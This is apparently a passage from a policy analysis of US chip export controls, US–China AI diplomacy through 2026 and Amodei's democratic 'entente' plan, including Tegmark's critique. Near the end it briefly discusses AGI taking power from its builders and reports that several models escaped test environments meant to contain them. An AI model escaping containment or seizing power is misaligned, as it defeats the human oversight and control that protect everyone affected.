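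Historians disagree about why the plan failed. Some blame Baruch, whose demand on the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. The veto made little practical difference, since other countries would probably have responded to a serious violation with force whatever the Security Council decided. But the Soviets also objected to foreign ownership and inspection, which were part of the Acheson–Lilienthal version too, so a softer negotiator might also have failed.

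Others think Stalin would have rejected any plan that left him without a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained detailed information about the American design. On this view, the American monopoly gave Washington little leverage because Stalin expected to end it. American sincerity is also in dispute. The United States kept making bombs during the negotiations and tested two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech.

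The first explanation suggests that better terms could have saved the deal, and the second that nothing could. Neither gives much support to the idea that a large lead makes a rival willing to bargain. The United States had a monopoly for four years, a far greater advantage than a few months in AI, and the Soviet Union spent those years catching up. McGuire could reply that Washington never had a means of slowing the Soviet programme comparable to its control over chips. That difference is real, but it would matter only if the controls convinced Chinese leaders that they could not catch up, and the American monopoly did not convince Stalin of that in 1946.

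The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit nuclear dangers in 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States still had several times as many warheads, but by then the Soviet Union had enough to retaliate, so it could accept an agreement without relying on American promises for its survival.

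## What has US control over chips won in talks with China so far?

Between November 2024 and November 2026, the US government banned the sale of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed it again, licensed a better one and then moved to close one of the largest loopholes in its controls. In the same period, China agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and that humans should take part in major military decisions. It also agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents with the US. None of these agreements limits the AI that China can build. When Washington did bargain with chips, it seems to have wanted rare earths, which China had restricted partly in response to American measures.

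That is little to gain from two years of chip policy, but it is a weak test of whether a lead gives Washington leverage, because neither government is publicly known to have proposed trading chips for limits on frontier AI.

| Episode | What the US held | What it gave | What it got | What China held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Tight chip controls | Nothing on chips | Agreement that humans decide on nuclear use | Its consent |
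| H20 reversal, July 2025 | A three-month-old ban on the H20 | Licences for the H20 | Access to rare-earth magnets, by one official's account | Licences for rare earths and magnets |
| H200 decision, from December 2025 | A ban on the H200 | Licences for the H200 | Very few orders | Control over what Chinese firms buy |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | A ban on better chips than the H200 | Nothing further on chips | Promises on minerals, aircraft and farm goods | Minerals and large purchases |
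| Washington visit, September 2026 | The same ban | Tariff cuts, which China matched | AI dialogue, incident channel, longer trade truce | Minerals |
| New rule and Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Limits on overseas data centres | Nothing on chips | An understanding on humans in military decisions | A threat of countermeasures |

### Two theories of leverage

American policy in these years followed two theories, sometimes both at once. One is that China will make concessions to get what it needs and cannot buy. On this theory, Washington should withhold the best chips, block ways around the ban and wait until the shortage makes Beijing willing to negotiate. If the theory is right, China should press for the controls to be eased, offer more as they tighten, and buy quickly whenever Washington allows a sale.

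Jensen Huang and David Sacks, one of President Trump's technology advisers, favour selling Nvidia's chips to China. Chinese developers who use these chips also write their programs for Nvidia's software, so switching to another chipmaker takes time. Sales keep these developers on Nvidia's chips and take customers away from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, so Washington keeps the option of cutting off supply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". If this theory is right, China will buy what Nvidia offers, Huawei will struggle to find customers at home, and a later threat to stop sales will produce concessions.

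Selling chips to China could reward Beijing for supporting Huawei, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 note. If Washington allows better chips each time Huawei catches up with the last ones, Beijing gets both a better Chinese chip and access to a better American one. This applies to sales the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022. Selling also works only if Beijing lets its companies keep depending on a rival, and Beijing has spent years trying to end that dependence.

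### The H20 and the rare earths

Nvidia designed the H20 chip in late 2023 to stay within US limits on sales to China. It has too little computing power to train large models well, but its memory makes it well suited to inference, which means running a trained model.

In April 2025, after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China added seven rare earths to its list of controlled exports. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, and China dominates their supply. On April 9, Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% and his administration sent Nvidia a letter restricting its H20 chip. The Commerce Department later warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate US export controls. China then held back licences for rare earths and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world.

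The US looked for something to trade in its talks with China. It restricted chip-design software for a time, then lifted the restrictions. In July, four days after Huang met Trump at the White House, Nvidia said it had been assured of licences for its H20 chip.

US officials disagreed about whether this was a trade. Lutnick suggested that the H20 was a concession in return for magnets, but only weeks before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". In July, officials also said for the first time that they had always meant the ban as a bargaining chip. This was a convenient claim, since they had just dropped the ban. The administration had never followed the April letter with a formal rule.

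If Lutnick was right, the US got China to lift a restriction on mineral exports in return for allowing H20 sales again. But that restriction had not existed at the start of the year, so the two measures roughly cancelled out. Rhodium Group read the US reversal as an implicit admission that China's leverage worked. Beijing had good reason to draw the same conclusion and to restrict minerals again the next time Washington tightened its controls.

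Rhodium distinguishes controls meant to hold back China's chip industry, such as those on chipmaking equipment, from controls Washington imposes to trade away. This matters for a bargain over AI because once Washington lifts a control in exchange for magnets, it can't also trade it for inspections.

The best evidence that dependence creates leverage is China's use of rare earths. Foreign manufacturers had come to rely on Chinese supplies, and when China slowed them, the manufacturers had no quick substitute and their governments had to negotiate. Huang's theory works only if Chinese AI companies come to depend on US chips in the same way. Beijing is working to prevent that, while Western governments mostly let their dependence on rare earths grow.

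### The H200, which China hardly bought

In December 2025 Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip more capable than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's best. According to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Commerce Department then reportedly issued licences to some Chinese firms, but by the Beijing summit in May 2026 Nvidia had reportedly shipped none of the chips because the Chinese Communist Party had restricted purchases. Also in December 2025, the administration paused plans to sanction China for Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American, because officials feared that sanctions would endanger the trade framework they had just agreed.

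Sales barely improved after that. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. In November, Bessent still described "a paucity of orders". He thought China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind.

This weakens the dependence theory, because Washington cannot threaten to cut off chips that China has already decided not to buy. The theory's defenders can answer that the American ban of October 2022 pushed China to stop relying on US chips, and Rhodium agrees that selling was arguably a workable strategy before then. If so, Washington lost that opportunity in 2022, and granting a few licences won't restore it.

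Advocates of denial say China is desperate for compute, so they also have to explain why it turned down a good chip. Perhaps Beijing accepted a slower year for its AI companies to guarantee Huawei a market. Chinese firms also may not have needed the H200, because they could get something better. Nvidia's more advanced B200s were reaching China through third countries, and Chinese developers could legally rent US chips in data centres abroad.

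Now that Washington has restricted the renting, Chinese orders for H200s should show which of these two explanations is right. If Chinese firms start ordering them in quantity, the earlier indifference came from the loopholes, and a stricter policy would give Washington more to bargain with. If orders stay low, Beijing is willing to go without the chips, and further denial will probably win little in the talks.

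### Three meetings in 2026

Huang joined Trump's delegation at the last minute for the Beijing summit in May, but the White House fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), mentions neither AI nor chips. It lists an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards to manage trade and investment. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls.

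The fact sheet also records a Chinese promise to address US concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Whatever the United States obtained from the H20 reversal in July 2025 had not resolved the shortages, because it was still asking for minerals ten months later.

A few days after the summit, China's foreign ministry said that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington issued no similar statement at first. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that Washington emphasized deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) explains Beijing's interest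 in stability as a way to gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls.

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September produced more on AI. The seventh item on the official Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The list includes nothing about chips or limits on frontier models. The White House text, quoted in The Next Web's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), closely matches the Chinese one but calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

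Some observers likened the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. It could still be valuable, because if an AI agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other, the victim would want to know whether anyone had ordered the attack. The agreement comes fairly close to the small deal that Beall proposed in May, and like that deal it may not have needed a US lead.

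The AI talks did take place alongside the chip dispute. Bessent worked on the channel at the trade consultations before the visit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also places the AI exchanges within those consultations. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai had expected trade officials to take over the subject and build the dialogue around export controls and the governance of models. McGuire and Thorbecke both wanted to keep safety apart from trade. But a bargain that exchanges chips for limits on AI would need officials with authority over both, so it may require handling safety and trade together.

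In November Washington tightened its controls just before the third meeting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the change. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, normally writes such rules itself, but the announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the main requirements:

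- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.
- They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the United States.
- Factories that make or package advanced chips have fewer ways to show that a design from an unapproved company falls outside the controls.

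The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Domestic events explain the timing at least as well as a plan to negotiate from strength. Rhodium Group calls the rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term and traces it to a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers. Leaks suggested that the Commerce Department had stalled action against the company after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. Bessent, who had pressed for action, then took over the policy.

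In Shenzhen, the United States reached an understanding with China that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it on television and added that it had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

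Compared with the earlier agreements, Shenzhen suggests that chip policy made little difference. China accepted the nuclear statement in 2024 under President Biden's strict controls, the incident channel in September 2026 after Trump had loosened them, and the military understanding three days after he tightened them again. All three are declarations or means of communication that required China to give up almost nothing. Three days was too short, though, for the new rule to change Beijing's calculations. The rule's effect on the talks may soon be easier to judge, since the two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December and the trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027.

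### What Beijing says and what it agrees to

When Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development in September 2026, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan's report, which has the phrase "Cold War script" in its headline, points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

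The Global Times gathered three Chinese researchers to criticise the essay. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, called the proposal hostile and said that Amodei accepted that China's cooperation was needed but still asked Washington to slow China down. Xiang has a point, because Amodei's request, like McGuire's plan, seems to leave China no way to get the restrictions lifted by cooperating.

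Xi still agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel less than two weeks later. The same thing happened in November. A foreign ministry spokesman called the new rule economic coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The next day Xi met Trump at the airport with a hug, a courtesy he had not shown any foreign leader since taking power.

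Official anger is therefore a poor guide to what Beijing will sign. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. They also insist that more curbs will only speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. That may be true, but a government that wanted the curbs lifted would say so even if it were false.

China's conduct is better evidence. It discouraged purchases of the H200, which suggests that it would not concede much for a chip of that grade. It also seems anxious to avoid further restrictions. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, who says that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". If that is right, a promise not to add controls may be worth more to Beijing than permission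 to buy an older chip. In return, China could offer to keep exporting minerals. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Garcia Herrero also says that officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions within the administration. That gives them a reason to court Trump and hope he overrules the hawks, rather than to offer anything on AI.

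### The offer nobody is known to have made

Supporters of maximum pressure can fairly say that no one has tried it. McGuire's plan calls for a lead of eighteen to twenty-four months and controls without large loopholes, and Washington had neither in this period. CSIS put the American lead in May 2026 at "mere months", smugglers were getting advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies could rent US chips abroad until the second half of November.

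It is also impossible to isolate the effect of chip controls, because the talks covered tariffs, soybeans, aircraft, Iran and Taiwan as well. If China eased the supply of a mineral, it could have done so in return for a chip licence, a tariff cut or simply a year of calmer relations.

The published results contain no sign that the United States asked China to limit frontier AI, or that China offered to, though officials may have raised it in private. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, responded to the September agreement by warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and said the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology. A binding limit on frontier models, checked by inspectors, would look a lot like what he rules out. Under that policy, even a much longer lead would not win such a limit, because the United States would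 not ask for one.

Congress may also restrict what a president can trade. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, accused Trump in September of having "negotiated away our export controls". Senators of both parties have backed bills on tracking chips and restricting chipmaking equipment, and these were added to the annual defence bill. Writing controls into law would make American threats more believable and protect the lead from a president who wanted a quick trade deal. But it could also make it harder for a later president to lift those controls in exchange for the limits on Chinese AI that advocates of bargaining from strength want.

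## How would a coalition of democracies use and share its lead?

Under the plan Dario Amodei calls an entente, a group of democracies would gain a lead in AI, use it to become militarily superior, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support them. As more countries accepted the offer, the remaining opponents would grow isolated, until they too were better off accepting it than continuing to compete.

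No such coalition exists yet. The United States has several programmes that give allies chips, models or a place in its supply chains, but Washington sets most of the terms and can change them alone. In June 2026 it barred all foreigners, including citizens of its closest allies, from using Anthropic's two most advanced models for eighteen days. The plan also assumes that the coalition can control the AI it builds, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the plan's best-known critic, thinks is unlikely.

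### Amodei's plan

Amodei set out the plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about what AI could do for health, poverty and work. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself, because it would also give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies must be strong enough to decide how powerful AI enters the world. North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei’s 2024 essay*, calls this the core of Amodei's naivety, since a hostile government could do great damage with AI much weaker than the West's.

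Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) quotes the central passage at length. It has five steps:

1. The coalition secures its supply of chips and scales up its AI quickly, while keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.
2. It uses the resulting advantage to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for support for its strategy to promote democracy.
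4. Its worst adversaries lose partners as other countries join.
5. Those adversaries eventually take the same offer. They give up competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid having to fight a stronger enemy.

Amodei says even a temporary advantage might be enough, so the plan does not strictly need a lead that compounds. But the coalition has to stay ahead until its last serious rival gives in, which could take much longer than winning over a country that mainly wants good software.

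If everything works, Amodei thinks the result could be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama was then arguing that liberal democracy had no serious competitor left. That did not last, partly because China grew rich while its Communist Party kept power. Amodei hopes democracies could turn superior AI into a lasting advantage. The analogy is a little odd, though, because the Soviet Union fell apart largely from within and never accepted an offer like the one in step five.

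Amodei also wants democracies to use AI to win what he calls the information war, by giving people in autocracies information their governments can't block. He thinks uncensored AI could help individuals undermine repressive governments. This is hard to combine with step five, because the coalition would be offering Chinese leaders a deal while helping their citizens to weaken them. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, would promise Beijing not to interfere in its affairs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #86* (2024), a review of Amodei's essay by a widely read AI blogger, raises the problem of how the plan's targets would respond when they learned about it.

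The same review cites the essayist T. Greer, who doubts whether the truth would favour democracy. Greer argues that liberal democrats can't win free and fair elections in the countries where most of the world's people live, and more information might not change that.

The name "entente" comes from RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. In a footnote, Amodei credits it to a forthcoming RAND paper that lays out roughly the same strategy. Tegmark attributes the term to both Amodei and RAND, and says others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". In more recent RAND work, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) call for a global security architecture that keeps relations among competing actors stable enough for people to build a good AI ecosystem. That goal assumes the competitors will remain,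 whereas Amodei's plan ends with them giving up.

### What Atoms for Peace exchanged

Amodei compares his proposal to share AI's benefits to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give some of their fissile material to a new international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most of the sharing happened under agreements between the United States and individual countries. The United States supplied research reactors, enriched uranium, technical papers and training. The recipients promised to use them only for peaceful purposes and accepted inspections.

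The same help could also let a country build a bomb sooner. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, which used heavy water from the United States. The United States also provided the first research reactors in Pakistan and Iran. It is hard to know how much difference this help made, since India had able physicists and other possible suppliers. The programme's inspections also grew into today's nuclear safeguards, the main means of policing the technology it spread. North asks whether the programme was a "damp squib", because the world ended up with a nuclear stand-off anyway.

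An AI coalition could share its technology more safely than Eisenhower shared nuclear technology, because a country that uses a model over the internet never holds the model's parameters. The country could still copy some of the model's abilities by distillation, as Chinese laboratories have. But the country would depend on a supplier that could switch off access at any time, whereas Pakistan kept its reactor even when its relations with Washington were bad.

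Amodei would also ask more of countries than Eisenhower did. Eisenhower asked for a promise about how they would use the technology, while Amodei would ask them to support a strategy for promoting democracy. A monarchy or a one-party state might reasonably see that as a threat to itself.

### What partners get from Washington

Sharing a lead could mean letting partners use the best models or buy the chips to train their own. It could also mean giving them part of the revenue or a vote on how the coalition uses its AI. Amodei's essay doesn't settle which of these sharing would involve. The American programmes since 2025 have dealt almost entirely with models, chips and supply chains.

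The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office in January 2025, was the most explicit attempt to set terms for sharing the US lead. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy advanced American chips almost freely. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under US arms embargoes were shut out. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where each country had a quota of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington to align its security and export rules with American ones. Companies that met American security standards could also apply for larger allowances.

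This was close to Amodei's exchange of benefits for support. But the middle tier included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India, so even democracies and NATO allies could face quotas. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. One of its reasons was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

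The replacement treats other countries mainly as customers. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme in which groups of US companies offer packages of AI chips, models, software and applications abroad, and the government helps arrange and finance the sales. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) objects that this ties partners into "dependent tech ecosystems". It interprets the plan as assuming that either the United States or China will supply a country's AI from top to bottom. Customers have some power because they can refuse to buy, but they have less once their hospitals and ministries run on one supplier's system.

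Pax Silica looks more like an alliance. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to finished chips. Its first partners included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to Energy Daily, which described Washington as vague about how the partnership would work in practice. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that new members such as Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina brought the total to more than 20 at a second summit on June 25, 2026. The United States committed $50 million in foreign aid, far less than the hundreds of billions its companies are investing in AI this year. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) quotes the US ambassador to the EU, who promised secure supply chains, less dependence on adversaries and "more power to private industry".

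Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, calls it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" (Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership*, 2026). One of its projects, a customs system starting in Panama, would help valuable AI equipment cross borders faster. In November 2026 ten countries, including the United States and India, agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Their declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

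| Arrangement | What a partner gets | Who decides | What a partner can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (January–May 2025) | Chips, up to a quota for most countries | US Commerce Department | Its tier or its quota |
| AI export programme (from July 2025) | The chance to buy American AI systems | US agencies and companies | Export licences, updates and support |
| Pax Silica (from December 2025) | Joint projects and more secure supplies | Member governments, with the United States leading | Mainly its place in future projects |
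| Use of Fable and Mythos (2026) | Access to a frontier model | Anthropic, unless the US government intervenes | All access, at once |

These programmes have done much more for the first step of Amodei's plan, securing the supply chain, than for the third, sharing the benefits. None gives partners a vote on American export rules or a share of AI companies' revenue. They also set few democratic conditions for partners. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar, both monarchies, joined Pax Silica in January 2026, bringing money, energy and land for data centres.

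### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Demand for Mythos Preview had already shown how much other governments might come to depend on American models. Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) report that Canada, Japan, the European Union and others sought access to it to protect their financial systems. Without such a model, a government can't easily find the weaknesses in its banks' software before an attacker who has one does.

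On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the response was disproportionate. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

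The Commerce Department issued the order, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation in the use of export controls to limit foreigners' access to frontier models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that it was also a reversal for a government that had spent a year encouraging foreigners to buy American AI.

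The EU joined the Pax Silica partnership at its second summit, which took place while the ban was in force. Helberg told the partners there that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". Commerce lifted the ban five days later, after a security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

The episode doesn't prove that Washington would use access to punish its allies. The ban was short, security concerns prompted it, and American customers lost the models too. But allies got no exemption, and nothing they had done or could do affected the outcome. Even under the AI Diffusion Rule, which set quotas, each country knew in advance which limits applied to it.

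The government also kept the power to impose another ban, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The day after the ban ended, the European Commission was still hoping for access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

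An ally that is shut out of the leading country's technology may decide to become less dependent, and the leader may value it more once it has. British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the two governments agreed then to go on cooperating. But in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country. Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and regained full cooperation with the United States in 1958.

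### What would make members stay

A country will stay in the coalition if membership is worth more to it than leaving, after allowing for the risk that Washington cuts it off. It could leave by building its own AI or by using China's.

Countries that build their own AI face very high costs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion this year, much of it on AI infrastructure, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can come close. It recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security and control matter more than cost. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said at Davos in January that countries like his should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the giant cloud companies). Lawfare describes national projects, including a French effort to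 expand domestic computing for AI, as a challenge to the idea that the contest has only two sides.

Chinese models are a cheaper alternative. The best are only months behind American models, on the estimates given earlier, and anyone can download and run many Chinese models without Beijing's permission. A ministry that lost access to an American model could have a somewhat worse one working fairly soon, which limits what Washington can demand in exchange for access. If the American lead grew to two years, the substitute would be much worse, so members would have more reason to stay in the coalition and less power to object to what the United States did.

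Some members have power because the coalition can't do without them. The Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML, Taiwan has the leading chip factories, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential equipment and memory. If these countries stopped cooperating, the coalition could neither deny chips to China nor make enough for itself. Other countries are seeking a similar position. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge notes that Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years. Countries that supply nothing essential have to rely much more on American goodwill.

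The United States could make its promises more credible by giving members something it can't take back. It could sell them enough chips for a serious laboratory, or place copies of frontier models in data centres in their countries. Either would reassure members but make the lead harder to protect, because chips can reach smugglers and every extra copy of a model is another target for thieves. A joint laboratory like the one Goldstein and Salib designed for the United States and China would give members the strongest assurance.

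The United States would give up less by offering its partners a vote. During the Cold War, it and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to communist countries through CoCom, a committee that worked by consensus. CoCom lasted from 1949 to 1994, despite many quarrels over how strict to be. Its members had a say over the common list and feared the same enemy. A modern version could give members a say in who may buy chips and guarantee them notice and a hearing before anyone cut off their access to a model. The United States would have to accept that its partners could sometimes overrule it.

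### Could the coalition control what it builds?

Everything so far assumes that the coalition's AI does what the coalition wants. Tegmark disputes that assumption in an essay published the same month as Amodei's. His argument has four main premises.

He takes Amodei's phrase "scaling quickly" to mean a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Amodei's plan does seem to need something like this, since a small improvement in chatbots would not give anyone military superiority.

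Tegmark next argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is racing at all, so this premise is less certain than Tegmark makes it sound. But a declared plan to overpower China could make it start racing.

Tegmark's third premise is that people will probably learn to build AGI before they learn to control it. His argument depends only on that order, not on the exact date. He thinks most alignment work has trained models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish an actual plan.

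Finally, Tegmark argues that an uncontrolled AGI would probably take power from whoever built it. He calls the race to build one a suicide race because both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. The coalition could not use AGI to threaten or reward other countries if it did not control it.

Tegmark's argument against the entente depends mostly on the third premise. If the coalition can control its AGI, the argument mostly fails, although the problems with allies and rivals remain. Amodei agrees that the danger is real but disagrees about whether people can manage it. Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that Amodei's essay assumes humans have kept control and then discusses whether democrats or autocrats will use that control, although how humans keep control may determine who ends up with it.

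Tegmark proposes going "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, such as driving cars or designing drugs. Each country would set safety standards in its own interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Developers of AGI would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, much as makers of jet engines must show a very low rate of failure, and nobody could sell AGI until its developers had shown that they could control it. The rules would cover building the most dangerous systems as well as selling them.

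He expects China to adopt such standards without a treaty, because its leaders don't want to lose control either. The two governments could then align their standards and jointly press everyone else to follow them. So his alternative, like Amodei's plan, ends with powerful states forcing others to accept their rules, but China would be one of the enforcers instead of the main target.

### What defenders reply

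The most common reply is that China would not hold back just because the West did. Aschenbrenner's and McGuire's doubts about arms control support this reply. China could also adopt strict standards for its companies while its army kept building AGI in secret. Tegmark would answer that a secret AGI is as dangerous to China as to anyone else, but that would restrain China only if its leaders agreed with him about the danger.

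Others think there are worse risks than Amodei allows. One commenter on his essay argued that the real disagreement is over whether losing control of AI is more likely than lasting authoritarian rule, and suspected that Amodei considers authoritarian rule much more likely. Another reply is that a developer could build AGI in a sealed laboratory and study it before releasing it. What researchers learned about its dangers would help governments decide what treaties they need. This works only if the laboratory can contain the system, and in 2026 several models escaped from test environments meant to contain them.

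A calculation with invented values shows how the first two disputes interact. Suppose a world led by democracies is worth 100, a world of controllable tools 80, a world led by an autocracy 20, and a world in which humans lose control 0. If the coalition races, it has an 80% chance of building AGI first, and China has a 20% chance. Whoever builds it keeps control with probability *p*. The expected value of racing is then *p* × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20), or 84*p*.

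If the coalition holds back, China also holds back with probability *h*. Otherwise China builds AGI alone. Holding back is therefore worth 80*h* + 20*p*(1 − *h*), and racing is better when *p* is greater than 80*h*/(64 + 20*h*).

| Chance that China also holds back | Racing is better if the chance of keeping control is above |
|---|---|
| 90% | 88% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 20% | 24% |

Someone who is sure that China would cheat can favour racing even if control is unlikely, while someone who trusts China to hold back needs to be very confident of control. Much of the argument over the entente is therefore about China as well as engineering. The example gives *p* the same value in every case. If a race makes both sides careless, as Tegmark expects, racing is worth less than the formula implies, though a large lead might instead give the coalition time to be careful.

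The boundary between tools and AGI is also hard to define. An agent that writes software for a day without help is a tool to the company that pays for it, yet it already has many of the abilities Tegmark worries about. A regulator would have to decide which products count as tools, including some that millions of people use, and companies would have a strong incentive to build systems that barely qualify.

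Amodei has moved towards Tegmark on standards. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and says the government should be able to block their release. He bases the proposal on the US aviation regulator, which Tegmark had also used as an example. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes and need stricter rules. But his proposed rules would apply within one country, and he still wants to keep powerful chips from China.

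### Where the entente would lead

The coalition's offer would lead to a demanding bargain if China accepted it, since China would have to stop competing. If China refused, the coalition would have to stay superior indefinitely, which is a form of dominance. Amodei's "eternal 1991" also describes dominance, with benefits for those who cooperate. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, attacks the idea as a "shockingly simplistic" contest between good democracies and bad autocracies.

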